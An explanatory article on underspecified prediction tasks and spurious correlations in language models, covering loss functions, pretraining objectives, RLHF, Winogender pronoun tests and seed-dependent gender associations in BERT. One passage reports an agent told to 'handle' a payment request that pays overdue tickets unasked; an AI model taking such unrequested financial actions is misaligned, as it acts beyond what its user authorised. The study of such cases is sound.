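# Task underspecification and spurious correlations in pretrained language models, and how to detect them

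## What a language model is trained to predict, and what its user wants

A language model assigns a probability to each word that could fill a given place in a text. McMilin (2024), in *Underspecification in Language Modeling Tasks*, gives such models sentences like "In 1953, ____ was a teenager." Both "he" and "she" are grammatical there, and a user who only wants a natural sentence can accept either. But a sentence like this in the training text has one particular pronoun in that place, and training gives the model credit only for that pronoun.

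Nothing in the sentence determines which pronoun belongs in the gap, so researchers call the prediction task underspecified. The model must still assign a probability to each pronoun, and it does so using patterns from its training text. Those patterns may link pronouns to years, places or jobs for reasons that have more to do with who wrote and collected the documents than with the person in the sentence. Such a link is a spurious correlation when the model relies on it even though it isn't a valid basis for the answer. Spurious correlations of this kind are hard to detect because each output, such as "In 1953, he was a teenager", looks fine on its own.

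### How training scores a prediction

Language models work on tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. BERT, a Google model that Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, introduced, has a vocabulary of 30,000 of them. For each place it has to fill, a model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020), in *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, set out the usual recipe: the model condenses the visible text x into a list of numbers θ, it holds a second list φ_w for each token w, and the score is the product θ·φ_w. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

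$$p(w \mid x) = \frac{e^{\theta\cdot\phi_w}}{\sum_{w'} e^{\theta\cdot\phi_{w'}}}$$

If "he" scores 0.85 higher than "she" and no other token gets a noticeable share, their softmax probabilities are about 0.70 and 0.30. The log probabilities are the natural logarithms of these numbers, −0.357 and −1.204. Programmers use logarithms because the probability of a whole passage is a product of many small numbers, and logarithms turn the product into a sum.

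The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is for one example simply

$$-\log p(y \mid x)$$

where y is the token that really stands in the text. The formula in *Understanding Scaling Laws with Statistical and Approximation Theory for Transformer Neural Networks* (2024) makes the strictness visible: it sums over the whole vocabulary, but multiplies each term by an indicator that equals 1 for the true token and 0 for all the others. Suppose the text has "she" and the model gave "she" a probability of 0.3. The loss is 1.204 nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). It is 1.204 whether the remaining 0.7 went to "he", which would have suited the user, or to "banana", which would not.

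Over many examples the picture changes, since different documents fill the same gap differently. Take 100 training sentences with the same visible text, 70 with "he" and 30 with "she", and let q be the probability that the model gives to "he". The average loss is

$$L(q) = -0.7 \ln q - 0.3 \ln (1-q)$$

Setting the derivative, −0.7/q + 0.3/(1−q), to zero gives q = 0.7, so the average loss is lowest when the prediction matches the frequencies in the data. That minimum is about 0.611 nats, compared with 0.693 for an even split and 0.765 for q = 0.9. Predicting "he" with complete certainty makes the loss infinite, because the model then assigns zero probability to the correct token in 30 of the sentences.

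More generally, the true conditional distribution of the next word is the unique minimiser of the expected loss, as Saunshi and colleagues state. The proof in *Toward a Theory of Tokenization in LLMs* (2024) splits the average loss into the entropy of the data, which no model can reduce, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the data's and is zero only when they match. In the example, the entropy is 0.611, and the even split adds a divergence of 0.082. So a model that gives even odds on the gender of an unknown teenager scores worse than one that reproduces the skew, even if a careful user would prefer the even odds.

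The 70 and the 30 are counts of sentences, not teenagers, and they apply to one particular input, which includes the year. If a corpus had "he" in 70 of every 100 cases after "In 1953" and in only 50 after "In 1993", the best-scoring model would shift its probabilities when the year changed, even though the sex ratio of teenagers did not shift in the same way.

Real models only approach this optimum. Saunshi and colleagues attribute the gap to imperfect optimisation, limited data, and limits on what a network can express. They also show that when the lists θ and φ are shorter than the vocabulary, as they are in practice, even a perfectly optimised θ guarantees a match only for certain weighted combinations of the token probabilities. Hardly any input occurs a hundred times word for word, so a model learns about 1953 and pronouns from sentences that resemble this one. The frequency argument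 is therefore a guide to the direction of training, but a poor way to calculate any actual model's output.

### One sentence under three pretraining objectives

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, which uses large amounts of unlabelled text. The common pretraining methods all use the loss above but differ in what the model is given before it predicts, as the sentence "In 1953, she was a teenager." illustrates.

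| Objective | What the model receives | What it has to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Masked | In 1953, ____ was a teenager. | she |
| Autoregressive | In 1953, | she |
| Mixed denoising, short gap | In 1953, ____ teenager. | she was a |
| Mixed denoising, continuation | In 1953, | she was a teenager. |
| Mixed denoising, large gap | In ____ teenager. | 1953, she was a |

BERT is trained with masked language modelling. Devlin and colleagues pick 15% of the tokens at random and train the model to predict them from the text on both sides. They replace 80% of the picked tokens with a special mask symbol and 10% with a random token, and leave the other 10% unchanged. They don't mask every picked token because the mask symbol never appears in the tasks for which people later adapt the model, and a model that had learned to predict only at mask symbols would be badly prepared for those tasks.

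Autoregressive modelling, the objective of the GPT family, trains a model to predict each token from only the tokens before it. At the pronoun, the input is only "In 1953,", so "the", "Eisenhower" and thousands of other tokens compete with "he" and "she". One step later, the input is "In 1953, she" and the target is "was". Devlin and colleagues explain that if a network with many layers could use the words on both sides, each word would indirectly become part of the input for its own prediction, making prediction trivial. They use masking to avoid this. An advantage of left-to-right prediction is that the model can generate text by repeatedly adding a token and predicting the next one from the longer text.

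Mixed denoising combines the two ideas. The developers damage a text and train the model to restore it. In *BART*, Lewis, Liu and colleagues (2019) tried several kinds of damage, including shuffling sentences and text infilling, which replaces a stretch of text with a single mask symbol. The stretches average three tokens and can have zero length, so the model must also predict how many tokens are missing. One part of BART reads the damaged text in both directions, and another writes out the original from left to right.

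*UL2* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022) describes such schemes by three numbers: the average length μ of a hidden stretch, the share r of the text that is hidden, and the number n of stretches. For a text of L tokens, the setting (μ = L, r = 1, n = 1) hides everything in one piece and comes close to autoregressive modelling. If the first P tokens stay visible, the setting becomes (L − P, 1 − P/L, 1), which is the continuation row of the table. UL2 mixes seven settings. The regular ones hide about 15% of the text in short stretches, a sequential one hides the end, and the extreme ones use very long stretches or hide about half of the text. A marker at the front of the input shows which of these three kinds is in use. *Birdie* (2024) describes a later version for GPT-style models that adds plain next-token prediction to the mixture.

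How a model predicts the pronoun depends on how much evidence it can see. A masked model or a short-gap denoiser would see "her mother" later in the same sentence and could use it, but an autoregressive model would have to predict the pronoun before seeing that phrase.

### What fine-tuning and human feedback change

A pretrained language model is trained to continue documents, which is mostly not what its users want. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) call the pretraining objective misaligned because predicting the next token of a web page differs from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. They addressed this in GPT-3, an autoregressive model from OpenAI, with a two-stage method that many later developers adopted.

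For supervised fine-tuning, Ouyang and colleagues had about 40 contractors write example answers to prompts, then trained GPT-3 further on roughly 13,000 prompts with such answers. The model is still trained to predict the exact text, but the text now comes from a contractor who tried to infer what the user meant rather than from whoever wrote the web page. The researchers told the contractors to skip prompts where the task was very unclear, so the hardest cases of missing information may be scarce in this data.

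Reinforcement learning from human feedback drops the exact text. Contractors rank between four and nine answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give the preferred answer a higher number. For a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l its loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A reward gap of 1 thus stands for a probability of about 73% that a contractor prefers the first answer. The language model then produces answers of its own, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts it to increase

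$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi^{RL}(y \mid x)}{\pi^{SFT}(y \mid x)}$$

Here π^SFT is the model after supervised fine-tuning, π^RL is the model in training, and β controls how strongly training penalizes π^RL for moving away from π^SFT. A variant adds a term for ordinary pretraining text. There is no longer one right wording, because "he", "she", "they" and a request for more information can all earn a high reward if the reward model scores them well.

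The second term can preserve a pronoun skew from earlier training, even though the objective as a whole seems to close the gap between training and use. The expression reaches its maximum when each answer's probability is proportional to π^SFT(y|x) · e^{r(x,y)/β}. If two answers differ only in the pronoun and the reward model scores them equally, the ratio of their probabilities is the same as it was under π^SFT. In theory, a 70/30 skew from the earlier stages therefore remains unless the contractors' rankings trained the reward model to score the pronouns differently. In practice, training may not reach the maximum, and the reward model may score one pronoun higher than another without anyone having intended it.

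### Pronouns as a test case

Pronoun resolution is the task of working out whom a pronoun refers to. It is part of coreference resolution, which links all the expressions in a text that refer to the same person or thing. *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) introduced a set of test sentences for pronoun resolution called Winogender schemas. They are named after the Winograd schemas, an older collection of pronoun puzzles that are easy for people and hard for programs. Each Winogender sentence has an occupation, a second person (the participant) and one pronoun. One pair begins "The paramedic performed CPR on the passenger even though she". The pronoun refers to the paramedic if the sentence continues "knew it was too late", and to the passenger if it continues "was already dead".

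The test sentences cover 60 occupations, with two templates for each. Each template is filled in with either a specific participant ("the passenger") or "someone", and with a female, male or neutral pronoun, which makes 60 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 720 sentences. The ending of each sentence determines whom the pronoun refers to, whatever its gender, so a program that links "he" to the paramedic but "she" to the passenger in otherwise identical sentences shows gender bias. To check that readers agreed with the intended answers, Rudinger and colleagues gave each sentence to ten online workers, and the majority chose the intended person in 718 of the 720. They note that the sentences can show that a system has gender bias but can't prove that it has none. *WinoPron* (2024), a later reworking of the sentences, adds that the original analysis treats different grammatical cases of a pronoun as equivalent and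 compares only "he" and "she" against employment statistics.

Tests of language models usually reverse the exercise by hiding the pronoun and measuring the probabilities of "he" and "she". It is still as clear whom the pronoun refers to, but nothing in the sentence now indicates that person's gender, which the visible pronoun used to supply. McMilin therefore treats the original sentences, with the pronoun hidden, as tasks without a settled answer, and adds versions that do have one by making the participant "the man" or "the woman".

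### What a black-box test can see

A black-box test uses only a model's inputs and outputs. The tester can write any input, change one word (a year, say) and compare the outputs. Token probabilities count as output where the provider offers them, and McMilin's tests need at least the five most probable tokens at each position. If "she" is not among the five, the tester knows only that its probability is no higher than the fifth token's. The tester can give a masked model the sentence with the gap left in. A GPT-style model normally needs an instruction that asks for the missing pronoun, and the wording of that instruction can affect the result.

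Black-box tests do not use the model's weights, the activity inside the network or the training documents. Methods that read or alter the network's internals are called white-box methods; McMilin mentions one by Vig and colleagues that looks for where gender bias is located in a network. Providers of commercial models rarely allow access to the internals, which is the practical reason to use black-box tests. These tests can show that a pronoun's probability changes with the year given in the input, but explaining the change requires an argument about how the training text was produced.

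## What it means for a task to be underspecified

Researchers use "underspecified" to describe at least four things: a single prediction, such as the pronoun for the unknown teenager of 1953; a user's request that leaves out something the model needs; a set of examples that fits more than one rule; and a training process that could have produced many different models with equally good test scores. These call for different remedies. For example, a user can supply a missing fact in the next message, but can't change which of the possible models the developer trained.

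### A prediction whose input holds no cause of the answer

McMilin defines the idea narrowly, in terms of causes. A task is unspecified if the input text contains no cause of the word the model has to predict, and well-specified if it does contain one. "My sister was born in 1940, and in 1953 ____ was a teenager" is well-specified for gender, because "my sister" makes "she" the right pronoun. Without the first clause, nothing in the sentence determines the pronoun's gender, so the task is unspecified.

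Most predictions are only partly specified, so McMilin splits a task into subtasks and calls the whole task underspecified when some subtasks are well-specified and others are not. For example, a fill-in sentence about a teenager contains enough information for named-entity recognition, the task of sorting expressions into types such as person, place or organisation, because the missing word refers to a person. But the sentence contains no information about the pronoun's gender.

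The split is visible in the arithmetic of the output. Suppose a model gives "he" a probability of 0.658, "she" 0.282, and all other tokens together 0.06. Then

$$p(\text{she}) = p(\text{he or she}) \times p(\text{she} \mid \text{he or she}) = 0.94 \times 0.30$$

If the training text has "she", the loss is 1.266 nats, which splits the same way into 0.062 for recognising that a pronoun for a person belongs there and 1.204 for the gender. More training can push the 0.062 towards zero but not the 1.204, because the input contains no more information about the gender.

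Tang and Jiang (2022), in *Gender Biases Unexpectedly Fluctuate in the Pre-training Stage of Masked Language Models*, measure these two parts separately. They add the probabilities of "he" and "she" to get what they call certainty (0.94 in the example), and divide one probability by the other to get a bias score (2.33). A model can therefore assign nearly all of its probability to the two pronouns without a proper basis for choosing between them.

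An unspecified answer may still be quite predictable. In "The nurse said that ____ would be late", the word "nurse" is good evidence about gender, since most nurses are women. But being a nurse doesn't make anyone a woman, so the task is still unspecified on McMilin's definition. A forecaster who wanted only to be right as often as possible would use the occupation and regard the task as partly settled, whereas McMilin treats any gendered prediction there as suspect, whether or not it matches the stereotype. She keeps occupations out of her sentences about dates because they are linked with gender in the world as well as in the text.

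Names are even harder to classify. In McMilin's account of a well-specified pronoun task, gender is a common cause of the text and the pronoun. A text containing "Maria" clearly fits this account, because a person's gender influences the name that parents choose. "Taylor" is only weakly associated with gender, and the definition sorts tasks into two classes but has no threshold for how weak the association can be before a task counts as underspecified.

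A tester can give a model an unspecified task at any time. It is harder to establish whether pretraining includes many such tasks, because few outsiders can inspect the training data. McMilin presumes that it does, and thinks they are most likely when an autoregressive model is predicting text near the start of a document, where it has little preceding text to use as context.

### Ambiguous requests and incomplete requests

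*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes ambiguous requests from those it calls underspecified. An ambiguous request has more than one reading, so the model can't tell which problem the user means. For example, "Meet me at the bank" is ambiguous in a town with a river, because "bank" could mean the riverbank or the place that holds your money. An underspecified request poses a clear problem but leaves out facts needed to solve it, as when someone asks "How much paint do I need for my bedroom?" without giving the size of the room.

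Huang and colleagues formally define the incomplete kind. A problem has variables, rules that connect them, some known values, and a target variable that the user asks about. It is underspecified if at least two complete sets of values fit the rules and the known values but give the target different values. Its degree k is the smallest number of additional variables whose values, whatever they are, would determine the target.

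Their example is a guessing game. The player knows that the animal can swim and has to decide between a shark, a dolphin, a penguin and a turtle. The player can ask whether it has gills, whether it lays eggs and whether it has feathers. No two of these questions separate all four animals, so k = 3. Some rounds need fewer than k questions. If the animal is a shark, the question about gills is enough.

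The sentence about 1953 fits this scheme with k = 1, since the person's gender is the one missing value. But in Huang and colleagues' test problems, some set of facts always settles the answer, though they acknowledge that missing information can't always be obtained in real tasks. The model could ask about the teenager's gender if the user has a particular person in mind, but there is no such fact to ask for if the user only wants a natural English sentence. The prediction is unspecified in McMilin's sense in both cases.

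A model can also answer an incomplete request correctly. Huang and colleagues gave a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 three sets of multiple-choice medical questions, first with only the patient's opening information and then with the full record. It chose the right option 58% to 69% of the time with the opening information alone, compared with 86% to 91% with the full record. General medical knowledge and the list of options narrow the choice considerably, even when the facts given leave several diagnoses possible, so a right answer is poor evidence that the input contained enough information to determine it.

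She, Liang and Kang (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, distinguish underspecification from ambiguity differently. They study agents, which are language models that act through tools such as a payment service. They treat ambiguity as a property of language, since words and sentences can have several meanings. They call a request underspecified when its wording and context together fail to single out the actions the user wants. In one example, a user tells an agent to "handle" a payment request, and the agent pays overdue tickets. It could equally have rejected the request, notified the user or asked what to do. The same instruction would be well-specified if the user had earlier explained how to deal with such requests.

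Both groups distinguish ambiguity from underspecification, but they disagree about what an underspecified request is missing. Huang and colleagues say that the user's intention is clear but information about the case is missing. In She and colleagues' example, the agent doesn't know what the user intends, so the instruction to "handle" something is ambiguous by Huang and colleagues' definition. Huang and colleagues add that ambiguity tends to be noticeable because the competing readings are present in the request, whereas nothing in the request shows that facts are missing. That seems right for "bank" but less so for a vague verb such as "handle", whose readings are not in the text.

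Some requests can be described as either ambiguous or incomplete. If a user who knows two people called Daniel writes "Send $30 to Daniel", the request can be called ambiguous because the name has two readings, or incomplete because the payment form's account number field is empty. We can't use Huang and colleagues' formula to choose between these descriptions, because anyone applying it can treat the user's intention as another variable with an unknown value.

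*Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) gives the example "the nurse handed the doctor her phone", which the definitions classify differently. The paper treats asking whose phone it is as a clear task with an ambiguous input. By Huang and colleagues' definition, the question is incomplete because it has one meaning but lacks a fact. By She and colleagues' definitions, the sentence is ambiguous, and a request that depends on it is also underspecified unless the context shows whose phone it was. The distinction between ambiguous and incomplete requests is still the easier one to build a test on, because a tester can delete a known fact from a complete problem and check whether the model asks for it, but can't delete an intention as cleanly.

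### Examples that fit more than one task

Users can also explain a task by showing examples of it. A language model can often pick up the pattern from a few examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning. But a few examples usually fit several patterns.

Tamkin and colleagues built a small benchmark, AmbiBench, to study this problem. The model must label each sentence X or Y, and each sentence has two features that could determine the label. Suppose "The researcher is in the museum" is labeled X and "The bear is in the meadow" is labeled Y. X could mean a human subject or an indoor location. "The bear is in the museum" would distinguish the two rules, because it is Y under the first and X under the second. The other two feature pairs are religious leaders with pronoun gender, and proper nouns with negation, which makes six tasks, one per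 feature.

How many examples does it take to settle the rule? If each feature is present in half the sentences and the two vary independently, n examples fail to separate them only when the features agree in every sentence or disagree in every sentence. The probability of that is

$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^n = 2^{\,1-n}$$

which is 1/2 after two examples, 1/16 after five, and about one in 524,000 after twenty. Tamkin and colleagues compared their participants and models with an ideal learner that guesses until the examples settle the rule and makes no mistakes afterwards.

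In their first experiment, people and models saw one example of each label and then had to label a third sentence. The two examples fit more than one rule, so only the instruction could show which rule was intended. An informative instruction named the feature, and an uninformative one had the words "category withheld" in its place. With the uninformative version, people and many models scored around 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing. With the informative version, people labelled every sentence correctly in all but one of the tasks, and two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, did nearly as well. The other models did poorly, including the original GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, and smaller OpenAI models also trained on human-feedback data.

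The second experiment gave up to twenty examples and revealed the correct label after each guess. Text-davinci-002 did clearly better than the human participants, though every model fell well short of the ideal learner. Without training on human feedback, the mid-sized GPT-3 model, curie, beat the largest, davinci. Feedback training made curie worse and davinci much better. Tamkin and colleagues conclude that neither a large model nor human-feedback data was enough without the other.

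They also fine-tuned ordinary language models on a small number of ambiguous prompts in which later examples resolved the ambiguity. The tuned models did far better on new ambiguous tasks and outperformed the models trained with human feedback. Fine-tuning on a comparable set of unambiguous tasks didn't have this effect, so practice with the format alone can't explain the gain. Training on human feedback may have similarly taught models to work out what a person wants.

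The label "human feedback" covers different training methods here. McMilin, who used the same two OpenAI models in her pronoun tests, lists text-davinci-002 as trained with supervised fine-tuning and only text-davinci-003 as trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. If so, text-davinci-002, which beat the human participants, learned from text that people wrote or rated highly, without any reinforcement learning. Tamkin and colleagues recruited a new participant for each prompt and explained almost nothing in advance, to match the model's conditions, so their human scores reflect no practice with the task. People with some practice would surely do better. The models date from 2020 to 2022 and developers have long since replaced them, so the scores are now of historical interest.

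Whether a set of examples settles a task also depends partly on which rules the learner is inclined to consider, which can differ between learners. In AmbiBench, people given the uninformative instruction scored 100% when the hidden feature was negation ("may not be in the film studio"). Logically, the two examples fitted the other rule just as well, but the word "not" apparently stood out so much that everyone chose the negation rule. The models did not show this preference.

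### Training processes that can return many models

More than one rule can fit a training set, even a very large one. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training process underspecified when it could return many models that score about equally well on held-out data, meaning data from the same source that the developers kept out of training. This is a problem only if the models behave differently on other data, because developers choose a model by its held-out score and can't use that score to tell these models apart.

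A model with two weights shows how this happens. Let its prediction be

$$f(x_1, x_2) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$$

and suppose that in all the available data x₁ and x₂ are equal and the correct answer is their common value. Then every pair of weights that adds up to 1 makes no errors, in training or in testing. Standard training by gradient descent adjusts the two weights by the same amount at each step, since their inputs are identical, and so the difference between them never changes. Starting weights of 0.3 and −0.1 end at 0.7 and 0.3. Starting weights of −0.2 and 0.2 end at 0.3 and 0.7. Give both models an input they have never met, x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, and one predicts 0.7 while the other predicts 0.3. The random starting point decided that.

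D'Amour and colleagues contrast this with what they call a structural failure. They cite a system for diagnosing skin cancer from photographs that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The marks reflect a doctor's judgement, which may rest on information that isn't in the picture, so a model has to use them to get the best score on the training data. Retraining it from another starting point would produce the same fault. When the training process is underspecified, however, identically trained models do equally well on the ordinary test but perform differently on a stress test, which probes a particular kind of behaviour.

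#### Models with similar scores and different gender associations

The first hint for gender came from *Measuring and Reducing Gendered Correlations in Pre-trained Models*, in which Webster, Wang and colleagues (2020) compared two published sizes of BERT and two of ALBERT, a relative of BERT that shares parameters between its layers. They trained a pronoun-resolution system on top of each model, ran it on the Winogender sentences, and measured how much more likely it was to link "she" than "he" to each occupation. They then correlated these differences with the share of women in each occupation, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. A correlation of 0 means that the model's preferences have no linear relation to the employment figures, and 1 means that the preferences follow the figures perfectly. The correlation does not measure the size of the preferences, so a model with tiny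 preferences can score high if they closely track the statistics.

The two ALBERT models both scored 0.92 on the ordinary pronoun test, but their gender correlations were 0.28 and 0.50. The ordinary score is therefore a poor predictor of the gender correlation, though this comparison doesn't isolate the role of chance because the models differ in size. Webster and colleagues couldn't rank the models by a single number, because the ALBERT model with the lowest correlation of the four here, 0.28, tied for the highest, 0.64, on a test of sentence similarity.

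D'Amour and colleagues then varied only the seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices. They pretrained BERT Large five times on the same text and fine-tuned each of the five models 20 times on each of two tasks, which gave 100 models per task. The tasks were pronoun resolution and rating how similar two sentences are. In the similarity task, they took sentences about many occupations, such as "a doctor is walking", and compared each one's similarity to "a woman is walking" with its similarity to "a man is walking". They again correlated the differences with the employment figures.

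In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) extended the experiment to 25 copies of the smaller BERT Base, training five pronoun classifiers on top of each copy. The copies differ in their starting weights and in the order of their training examples.

| Models | What differs | Task score | Gender correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 public BERT and ALBERT models | Size and architecture | 0.91 to 0.93 (pronouns) | 0.28 to 0.50 |
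| 5 BERT Large models, 20 fine-tunings each | Seeds | 0.87 to 0.90 (sentence similarity) | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| 5 BERT Large models, 20 fine-tunings each | Seeds | 0.960 to 0.965 (pronouns) | 0.26 to 0.51 |
| 25 BERT Base models, 5 classifiers each | Seeds | 0.626 ± 0.012 (Winogender sentences) | 0.1 to 0.7 |

The task scores come from different tests, so they aren't comparable between rows. Within each row, the scores are close together but the gender correlations are far apart. D'Amour and colleagues found hardly any relation between a model's score and its gender correlation. The rank correlation between them was 0.08 on the pronoun task and 0.21 on sentence similarity, where the uncertainty range reached down to about zero. So a developer who picked the most accurate of the 100 models would be picking the strength of the gender association more or less at random.

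#### How much of the variation comes from pretraining

Each of these models depends on at least two random seeds, one for pretraining and one for fine-tuning on the task. D'Amour and colleagues found that models from the same pretraining run tended to cluster, especially on the pronoun task. The ratio of the variance between pretraining runs to the variance within them was 7.9 for the gender correlation on that task and 9.7 on sentence similarity, where a value near 1 would suggest that pretraining had no effect. They offer these ratios as descriptions because the data probably don't meet the assumptions of a formal test.

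Sellam and colleagues measured the effect better, with 25 pretraining runs. They averaged the gender correlation over the five classifiers of each run and got 0.45 ± 0.11 across runs. They then averaged random groups of five classifiers drawn from all the runs, and these averages spread by only ±0.05. If the pretraining run made no difference, the two spreads would be about the same. Instead, the variance of the run averages was nearly five times that of the random-group averages (0.0121 against 0.0025), and a ratio of five is expected if the classifier seed has no influence. The published figures are rounded, so this ratio is rough, but it indicates that little of the variation came from the classifiers.

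As a further check, Sellam and colleagues trained 25 more classifiers on each of five pretraining runs. Seed 0 had an average correlation of 0.368 and seed 1 had 0.571, a difference of 0.203 with a p-value of 0.009. That p-value probably overstates the evidence a little, because they singled out seed 1 after seeing in the plot that it was unusual. The size of the difference matters more, because it exceeds the effect of a treatment they tested for reducing the correlation. They continued pretraining on text in which they had randomly swapped masculine and feminine pronouns, and this lowered the correlation by 0.162 on average. Anyone who compared one treated model with one untreated model from another seed could therefore easily conclude that the treatment had failed, or that it had worked twice as well as it did.

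The seeds matter most where the test differs from the training data. Sellam and colleagues looked at natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. On ordinary test items, two models from different pretraining runs gave the same answer 90.1% of the time, compared with 93.6% for two models from the same run. On items where a common shortcut (judging by shared words) leads to the wrong answer, agreement dropped to 81.9% for models from different runs and 88.3% for models from the same run. Accuracy on those items varied by nearly 20 percentage points across pretraining seeds.

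These experiments train the models further on a particular task, which could itself introduce or amplify an association. D'Amour and colleagues avoided this by running their five BERT models directly on StereoSet, a test that offers a stereotyped, an unstereotyped and a nonsensical way to complete a text. The five models' overall scores spanned 3.35 points, a wider range than that of the top six models on the public leaderboard in October 2020, even though those six differed in size, design and training data. The five differed less in how often they rejected nonsense than in how often they preferred stereotypes, as one would expect if pretraining rewards sensible text but does little to favor one sensible completion over another.

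Tang and Jiang gave masked models the sentence "____ is a [profession]" for 923 professions and tracked the ratio of "he" to "she" through pretraining. In RoBERTa, a variant of BERT with a revised training recipe, the ratio kept fluctuating well after the loss had levelled off. Over the second half of a run of one million steps, its standard deviation was between 21% and 95% of its mean, depending on the profession. If the ratio averages 4, a standard deviation of 21% means that it typically moves between about 3.2 and 4.8, which changes the share of "he" from 76% to 83%. At 95%, the typical range would include ratios below 1, and the more likely pronoun could change from one saved version of the model to another.

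The ratio was no steadier for professions where the model was more certain that a gendered pronoun belonged in the gap, and how often a profession appeared in books made no real difference either. Tang and Jiang also compared five pretraining seeds of BERT, averaging over the late part of each run, and the scores for individual professions correlated at only about 0.60 between seeds. They used essentially one sentence pattern, and they warn that scores from such patterns don't directly predict bias in a real application.

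All of these experiments used masked models with at most 340 million parameters, so they don't measure variation in larger or autoregressive models. Sellam and colleagues mention ten GPT-2 models, released in 2021 by a project called Mistral, that would allow a similar comparison for next-token prediction. Tang and Jiang left out GPT-2 because they didn't expect it to behave like the much larger GPT-3.

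### Whether an unspecified task implies an underspecified training process

McMilin's definition concerns one input and D'Amour and colleagues' concerns the choice among models. Neither condition implies the other.

An input can be unspecified even when the training process fully determines the model's predictions. In the earlier example with 70 "he" and 30 "she", the average loss had a single minimum, so a training process that always reached it would produce the same 70/30 skew from every seed, even though nothing in the sentence determines the pronoun. D'Amour and colleagues would class this as a structural failure, and they name selection bias in data collection as one cause of such failures.

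The original Winogender test is the reverse case. Its tasks are well-specified because the end of each sentence determines whom the pronoun refers to. Yet the 25 BERT models relied on gender to very different degrees, because neither their training text nor their scores determined how much they would rely on it.

In practice the two conditions often occur together, and the loss function helps to explain why. Replacing the 70/30 prediction with an even split raises the loss at that gap by 0.082 nats. If such gaps made up one in a thousand training predictions, the average loss would rise by 0.00008 nats, far too little to show up in an ordinary test score. Training therefore pulls the model only weakly towards the skew in the text, and models trained from different random seeds can, by chance, match that skew to different degrees.

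Tang and Jiang's sentences are an example of both, since "____ is a [profession]" contains no cause of the pronoun and the predictions differ between seeds. Their correlation of 0.60 gives a rough estimate of how much of the variation is common to all seeds. If each seed's score for a profession is the sum of a common part and an independent part of equal variance in each seed, the common part accounts for 60% of the variance and the part specific to the individual run accounts for 40%. The text, the architecture and the training recipe could all contribute to the common part.

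McMilin's tests require only a single off-the-shelf model, because they are designed to find inputs that don't determine which pronoun is correct. But measuring how strongly BERT, or masked training in general, associates a profession with men requires several pretraining runs. D'Amour and colleagues therefore advise treating any one stress-test result as a fact about the saved model that produced it.

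## Spurious correlations, shortcuts and facts about the world

Comparing seeds shows how much a model's reliance on an association varies between training runs, but not whether the model ought to rely on it. Researchers who discuss that question use the word "spurious" in several senses. In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it arises by coincidence or because something else affects both things, rather than from a causal link between them. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of spurious correlations in machine learning, starts from this sense. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, illustrate it with the range of the tide and the brightness of the night, which are correlated because both depend on the phase of the moon. Stopping the tide wouldn't change the light, but someone who knew only how bright the nights were could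 still predict the tides fairly well.

Much of what a language model learns is like this. The word "umbrella" helps it predict "rain" later in the sentence, although umbrellas don't cause rain. For language models, the definition of a spurious correlation therefore has to depend on how people use them. A correlation is spurious if the model relies on it and, in the setting of use, the correlation either doesn't hold or isn't a proper ground for the answer. The same association can then be spurious in one application and sound in another.

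### Three associations

Paraphrase detection means deciding whether two sentences have the same meaning. Paraphrases usually share many words, so a model can do well by measuring overlap, but it would also accept "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog" as paraphrases. Suppose that 90% of high-overlap pairs in a collection of news reports are paraphrases, but only 30% in a collection of contract drafts, where lawyers argue over single words. A model that relies on overlap alone would be right about most of these pairs in the news reports and wrong about most of them in the contracts. The association between overlap and paraphrase doesn't hold in the contracts, so it is clearly spurious there.

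The link between "nurse" and "she" reflects a real pattern in the world. If nine in ten nurses at a hospital are women, a program that writes "she" for every nurse is right about 90% of them and wrong about every man. The association is useful for estimating how many women's changing rooms the hospital needs, but not for choosing the pronoun in a reference for one particular nurse, who may be a man. Webster and colleagues are concerned with this second kind of use when they object to models that predict mainly from previously learned gender associations instead of from evidence in the input.

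A model that favours "he" in "In 1850, ____ was a teenager" relies on a link between the year and gender. That link is false of teenagers, since about half of them were girls in 1850, as in any other year, but it may well be true of the texts that mention 1850. Whether it counts as spurious under the definition depends on whether the answer is supposed to be about people or about texts.

### Easy features in place of the right ones

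Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under more demanding conditions. They distinguish shortcuts from two other kinds of rule that fit the training data. An overfitted rule works only on the training data. A shortcut also works on new data from the same source, but fails when the data differ systematically from the training set. The intended rule works on those data as well.

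Their demonstration uses pictures of stars and moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. Rules based on shape, position, or the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) all fit these images perfectly. A simple three-layer network learned the position rule, and its accuracy fell to chance once position no longer predicted the category. Nothing in the training images indicated that people would classify them by shape. A convolutional network, which scans the whole image with the same small filters, could not have taken this shortcut.

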